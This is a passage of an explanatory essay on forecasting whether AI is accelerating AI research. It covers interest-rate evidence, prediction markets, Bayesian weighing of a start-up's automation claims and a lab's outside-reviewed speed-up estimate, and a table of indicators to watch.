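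The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, with curvature at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to a drop of almost 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe as a response to good news about a useful technology.

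Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards rich households that save more, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Either would lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. The two effects could partly cancel out in the overall level of rates.

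Theory also doesn't settle whether yields should rise or fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people who expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much AI labour they control. In that model, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3%. Andrews and Farboodi cite a later paper by Maresca for a mechanism that makes yields fall. The bond study is therefore fairly good evidence that investors pay attention to AI releases, but very weak evidence about what they expect AI to do.

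### Why prices may not reveal beliefs

An investor who is sure that transformative AI is coming may have no good way to profit from it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that such a bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or already so rich that the money hardly matters. The sensible response is to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates.

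An investor could still profit before AI arrives if other investors changed their minds about it. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.97% to 5%, a bond making a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But the bet depends on when other investors change their minds, and someone who is right about AI but bets ten years too early could run out of money before they do.

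Rapid growth might also leave people as keen to save as they are now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection, in which new products keep extra money valuable however rich people become. If AI were likely to produce an expensive treatment that added 30 years of healthy life, many people would save for it. Rates might also stay low if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI made the future so uncertain that they saved as a precaution.

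Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. A share that pays $1 next year, with payments growing at 2% a year and a discount rate of 6%, is worth 1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = $25. If AI raises growth to 4% and each extra percentage point of growth adds one point to the discount rate (a curvature of 1), the discount rate rises to 8% and the share is still worth $25. If each extra point of growth adds two points (a curvature of 2), the discount rate rises to 10% and the price falls to about $17. A single company's share price also depends on its competitors, margins and need for new capital.

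Traders can bet on the exact question in prediction markets, but these markets work poorly for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI builds its own successor by the end of 2028, and the market pays no interest on stakes. Two-year US government bonds yield 4.86%, so a bet has to return about 10% over two years just to match them. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% therefore won't bet against the contract unless its price is above 14 cents, and one who thinks it is 60% won't pay more than 55 cents. When there are few traders, a modest bet can also move the price a long way. Somebody also has to decide whether the AI did the work without people, so the price partly reflects how traders expect that person to rule.

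## How should a forecaster weigh a new claim?

On 2 December 2026 Discovery Loop reported that it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. A forecaster who had previously given the company a 10% chance of having doubled its research speed should now give it about 18%. That answer comes from a procedure that works for any claim of this kind:

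1. Place the claim on the ladder of six claims set out at the start, from staff using AI to investors making a profit.
2. Rewrite it as a question with a measure, a threshold and a date.
3. Choose a starting probability from comparable cases.
4. Judge how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement if the claim were false.
5. Look for evidence the speaker does not control.
6. Count repeated reports only once.
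7. Publish the probability and what would change it.

The starting probability should come from other companies' records. A forecaster who lets the announcement influence the starting probability, and then adjusts for the announcement, counts the same evidence twice.

### What Discovery Loop's numbers measure

On its website, Discovery Loop describes a loop as proposing an experiment, running it, examining the results and refining the approach. The 5,000 figure therefore counts attempts, roughly 50 a day since August. Dean writes that the agents were working on models, infrastructure and "subproblems for future directions", but he gives no success rate or typical size of improvement.

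A forecaster can't tell how much 5,000 loops improved a system without knowing what share of them succeeded and how much each success helped. Suppose each successful loop makes the system 1% better and the gains multiply. If one loop in 1,000 succeeds, the system ends up 5% better. If one in 100 succeeds, it ends up 64% better, and if one in ten succeeds, it ends up about 145 times as good.

Some of the successes may also be luck. If all 5,000 changes were useless and the company tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 250 would look like improvements. Testing the apparent winners again would remove most of these, but Dean doesn't say whether the company did so.

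On "various metrics", the post puts the company's productivity per person at ten or more times what the team has seen elsewhere. Dean doesn't name the metrics, the other workplaces or the period he is comparing. He also doesn't say how much of the difference comes from AI, and there are several other possible causes:

- The company could be very selective, and held more than 400 interviews to assemble a team of 43.
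- Its staff have no old code to maintain and no product to support.
- It has plenty of computing power. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised on the launch, mentions a long-term partnership with Alphabet for cloud and computing resources. Researchers with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size, whether or not AI designs them.

Even a real tenfold gain might not double the speed of research. If the gain were in code written per person, the method applied earlier to Anthropic's code counts would imply software progress about 1.9 times as fast. Allowing for AI's tendency to write longer code lowers that estimate to about 1.6 times.

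The 5,000 loops support the first claim on the ladder, that staff use AI in their work. The productivity figure is a version of the second, that they produce more. Dean makes no claim about the third, that AI progress is faster as a result. He hints at the fourth, AI that builds its successor without people, when he says "we're starting to close the loop", but the remark is too vague to grade. The third claim is still the best one to test, because it is the lowest on the ladder that would distinguish Discovery Loop from any company whose engineers use AI well.

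### Writing the question

A usable version of the third claim is the question "On 2 December 2026, was Discovery Loop's research at least twice as fast as the same staff could have managed with the same chips and no AI?" The measure of speed could be the time the company takes to halve the training compute needed for a fixed score on an agreed set of tasks.

A company could work twice as fast as it would with no AI and still have no advantage, because every serious competitor uses coding agents. An investor would learn more from comparing the company with an equally good team that uses the best AI tools on the market. Being twice as fast as that team would be much harder, so forecasters should start from a lower probability.

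### A starting probability

The closest comparisons are the four other start-ups that raised money on similar promises in 2026. One of them, Recursive, has set records in small training contests, but none of the four has published a measured research speed-up.

A common rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no successes in four cases, this gives 1 in 6, or 17%. This calculation counts all four cases as failures, but nobody has measured them.

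Anthropic's progress has been measured better, and the evidence from its code and benchmark scores suggests that AI by itself sped up that progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 in late 2026, which is short of a doubling. Discovery Loop says it builds on frontier AI models, so other companies can probably get much of the same help. But Discovery Loop works on machine-learning problems with measurable results, where AI helps most, and it could organise the whole company around AI agents from its first day.

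A starting probability of 10% is reasonable. It is an illustration, and 3% or 25% would also be defensible.

### If the claim were false

Suppose there was an 80% chance that Discovery Loop would publish a post like this if it had doubled its research speed, and a 40% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability that it doubled its speed from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% (odds of 2 to 9).

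The ratio is low mainly because Dean was free to choose the metrics. Suppose a company tracks ten unrelated measures of productivity. If AI has doubled its research speed, each measure has a 50% chance of showing a tenfold gain, and if it hasn't, each has a 10% chance. If the company names one measure in advance and then reports a tenfold gain on it, the ratio is 5. If it instead reports whichever of the ten did best, it will almost always find a tenfold gain when the claim is true, but it will also find one 65% of the time when the claim is false, so the ratio is only about 1.5.

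The post also announced a funding round and invited job applications, so Dean had good reason to include something impressive. But a baseless figure would damage his and his co-founders' reputations, which keeps the ratio above 1.

The same estimate should account for evidence a company has not offered. A company with a striking result might have entered a public contest, as Recursive did. Dean says only that Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. But three months is a short time, and a company with a real advantage might prefer to keep it secret.

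Here is how the answer changes with the inputs:

| Starting probability | Post 1.2 times as likely if true | Post 2 times as likely if true | Post 4 times as likely if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 11% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 25% | 29% | 40% | 57% |

Two forecasters who disagree about Discovery Loop should therefore compare their starting probabilities first, because raising the starting probability from 3% to 25% changes the final estimate more than any plausible reading of the post does.

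### Evidence the company does not control

An outside test would be much more informative. Suppose a fair test would show a doubling 50% of the time if the company had achieved one and 5% of the time if it hadn't. A positive result would then be ten times as likely if the claim were true, and would raise the probability from 18% to 69%. A forecaster who started at 3% instead of 10% would reach 38% after the post and a positive test, and one who started at 25% would reach 87%. A negative result would lower the 18% to about 10%, roughly where it was before the post. The drop is limited because the test is assumed to miss a real doubling half the time.

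The test has a ratio of 10 only if the company can't choose which results people see. If the company could commission five independent tests and publish only the best, it would have a positive result to publish 97% of the time if the claim were true and 23% of the time if it were false. The ratio would fall to about 4, and the published result would raise the probability that the claim is true to only 49%. The tester should therefore pick the problems after the company has finished building its system, and commit to publishing the result.

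*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests a suitable design, which compares people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on the same research tasks. For Discovery Loop, a fair comparison would need the same computing power for all three groups and researchers about as skilled as the company's own.

Investors' decisions are weaker evidence than a test. Alphabet joined the round, but it also supplies the company with computing power. Lightspeed had already co-led rounds for Ricursive and Ineffable, and Kleiner Perkins had co-led Mirendil's. A fund that backs several competitors may be betting that one of them will succeed, without a strong view on which.

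Sales would be stronger evidence. If the companies now looking at early results become customers and renew at full price after a year, they will have tried the system on their own problems and found it worth the money. Even that would be better evidence that the product is useful than that research has doubled in speed.

### Ten stories, one source

Stanciuc covered the post the same day, as did BNN Bloomberg (2026), in a story by Reuters staff. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) followed within hours and attributed the 5,000 loops to the company.

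A story that repeats the figures in Dean's post has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has already read the post, because the reporter would have written the same story whether or not the figures meant anything. Ten such stories leave the probability at 18%. Someone who treated each as new evidence with a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 1,024 and end up more than 99% sure.

A story does add something if it includes information the reporter found independently. For example, Stanciuc's mention of the August valuation talks did not come from Dean's post, but it concerns the share price, so it has very little bearing on the speed of research.

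It helps to trace each figure to the person who first measured it. If several articles rely on the same person's measurement, they count as one piece of evidence, no matter how many experts they quote reacting to it.

### Publishing the forecast

A complete forecast for Discovery Loop could read: "There is an 18% chance that AI had at least doubled the company's research speed by 2 December 2026. A positive outside test would raise this to about 69%, and a negative one would lower it to about 10%. More press coverage of the same post would not change it. The next review is on 30 June 2027." Writing down the possible changes in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

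The probability that a claim is true can be very different from the probability that anyone will establish it. If the claim has an 18% chance of being true, the test described above has a 13% chance of coming out positive. If there is a 20% chance that anyone runs and publishes such a test by June 2027, the chance of a published positive result by then is less than 3%. A prediction market contract that pays $1 if an outside test confirms the doubling by then should therefore trade at about 3 cents. A reader who took that price as the probability that the claim is true would underestimate it by a factor of about seven.

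### A laboratory with an outside reviewer

Anthropic made a comparable claim in September. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that research was at least 1.5 times as fast. METR's assessment, published in November, put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

The question could be: "In October 2026, were Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks at least 1.5 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025?" A threshold of 2 would be less useful because METR's main estimate was 1.9, so a small change in method could decide the answer.

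A forecaster who again starts from 10% and gives Anthropic's own statement a ratio of 2, the same as Dean's post, reaches 18%. If METR, the outside reviewer, would have reported a pace of about 2 times with 60% probability if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, its report has a ratio of 6 and raises the probability to 57%. For Anthropic, a starting probability of 25% is easier to defend, given how much its engineers' output had already grown, and the same two ratios raise it to 80%.

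METR's review deserves a high ratio because METR was free to disagree with Anthropic and did. It criticised Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts. No comparable reviewer has examined Discovery Loop's "various metrics".

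The ratio would be higher if Anthropic had redacted less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. The estimate of 1.4 that included other developers' models also falls below the threshold. On these invented numbers, a ratio of 10 instead of 6 would have given a result of 69%, so the redactions and the remaining doubts about method lowered the result by about 12 percentage points.

The rule about repeated reports applies here too. AP, Lorica and Bot Mutiny all describe the same assessment. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day and based it on the same visit, so it isn't a second independent finding either.

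### What to watch

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need to judge whether the acceleration could sustain itself. They think the largest gaps are in data on how fast methods are improving inside the laboratories, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to the research. The table combines the most useful items from both lists.

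| Indicator | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it | What is missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a fixed score | Falls faster than before, for models of several sizes | Falls at the old rate, or only for small models | Companies have published little about training compute since 2024 |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does as well as mixed teams, including on choosing ideas | Mixed teams stay well ahead | Trials are expensive, and most existing tests cover coding |
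| Benefit of each new model | Research effort rises by more than about 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | It rises by much less | Nobody has run a randomised trial of a new model against the previous one |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Rises for advances used in released models | Rises only for minor optimisations | It is hard to divide credit between people and AI |
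| Researchers' time | Moves from writing code and running experiments to directing and checking AI | Stays the same, or checking uses up the time saved | Priorities can shift for other reasons |
| Compute used to run AI for research | Grows faster than compute used to serve customers | Grows only as fast as the company | Companies rarely publish the split, or its share of research spending |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises while chip prices and training runs stay steady | Falls as the company hires | Larger training runs also raise it |
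| Number of researchers | Falls while progress continues at the same pace | Has to rise to keep up the pace | Can keep rising until AI removes the last human bottleneck |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI chooses which large training runs to start, and results hold up | People still make or rewrite nearly all the choices | Written permissions may differ from what staff really do |
| Defects in AI's work | Stay rare as people review less | Become more frequent, or take longer to find | Existing checks may catch human errors better than AI's |
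| Staff estimates of their own gains | Rise in repeated surveys with the same questions | Stay flat as models improve | People misjudge their own speed |

The indicators test different claims on the ladder. For example, more time spent directing AI supports the first claim, while the benefit of each new model is evidence about the fifth, self-sustaining acceleration. Combining two indicators can often rule out an innocent explanation. A company may run more AI for research simply because it has grown, but this is less likely if its use of AI to serve customers has grown much more slowly.

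Staff estimates come last because they are among the easiest to collect and the hardest to interpret, as METR (2026) found when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. Dean gives even less detail about how Discovery Loop reached its tenfold figure.

The information a company will readily publish tends to be the least useful. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low in commercial sensitivity, and expect companies to advertise good results and perhaps leave out bad ones. They rate how a company divides its computing power and what part AI plays in its major decisions as highly sensitive. They suggest that companies could report some of the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the industry. These totals would help someone forecasting the whole field, but not an investor choosing between Discovery Loop and Recursive.

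Most of these measures also show automation only after it has happened. If AI took over the last task holding back a company's research, such as choosing the overall direction, progress could jump while most of the measures barely moved. Every measure of AI use could also rise sharply while progress hardly changed. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a measure of the speed of progress, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score, than to any measure of use.

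Few measures also have an agreed value at which they should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive. The threshold of 15% per point in the table is an exception, but it depends on uncertain estimates of how fast methods improve. Forecasters have to set most thresholds themselves, and should do so before they see the data.

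### Two opposite errors

Large investments are weak evidence that a claim is true. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion from well-known funds and more than 200 individuals, including several of the field's most respected scientists. But if most of the individuals followed the two lead funds or trusted the founders, their investments reflect only a few independent judgements. Investors were also judging the chance of profit, rather than whether the claim was true. In the earlier calculation, buying shares at the $10 billion valuation reported in August was worthwhile with only a 7% chance of a very large success. An investor could therefore have bought shares while thinking they would probably lose the money, and without believing that research had already doubled in speed.

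The opposite error is to dismiss a claim because the speaker profits from it. A financial stake usually brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the probability stays near its starting point of 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the company was more likely to publish the statement if the claim were false than if it were true. A financial stake alone doesn't show this, but other evidence can, for instance when a company offers vague praise where one with real results would have given numbers.

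Anthropic stood to gain a great deal if investors believed its September claim, but METR's evidence later supported the claim. A forecaster who had cut the probability from 10% to 2% out of distrust would have reached only 11% after METR's assessment, while one who had ignored Anthropic's statement and stayed at 10% would have reached 40%.
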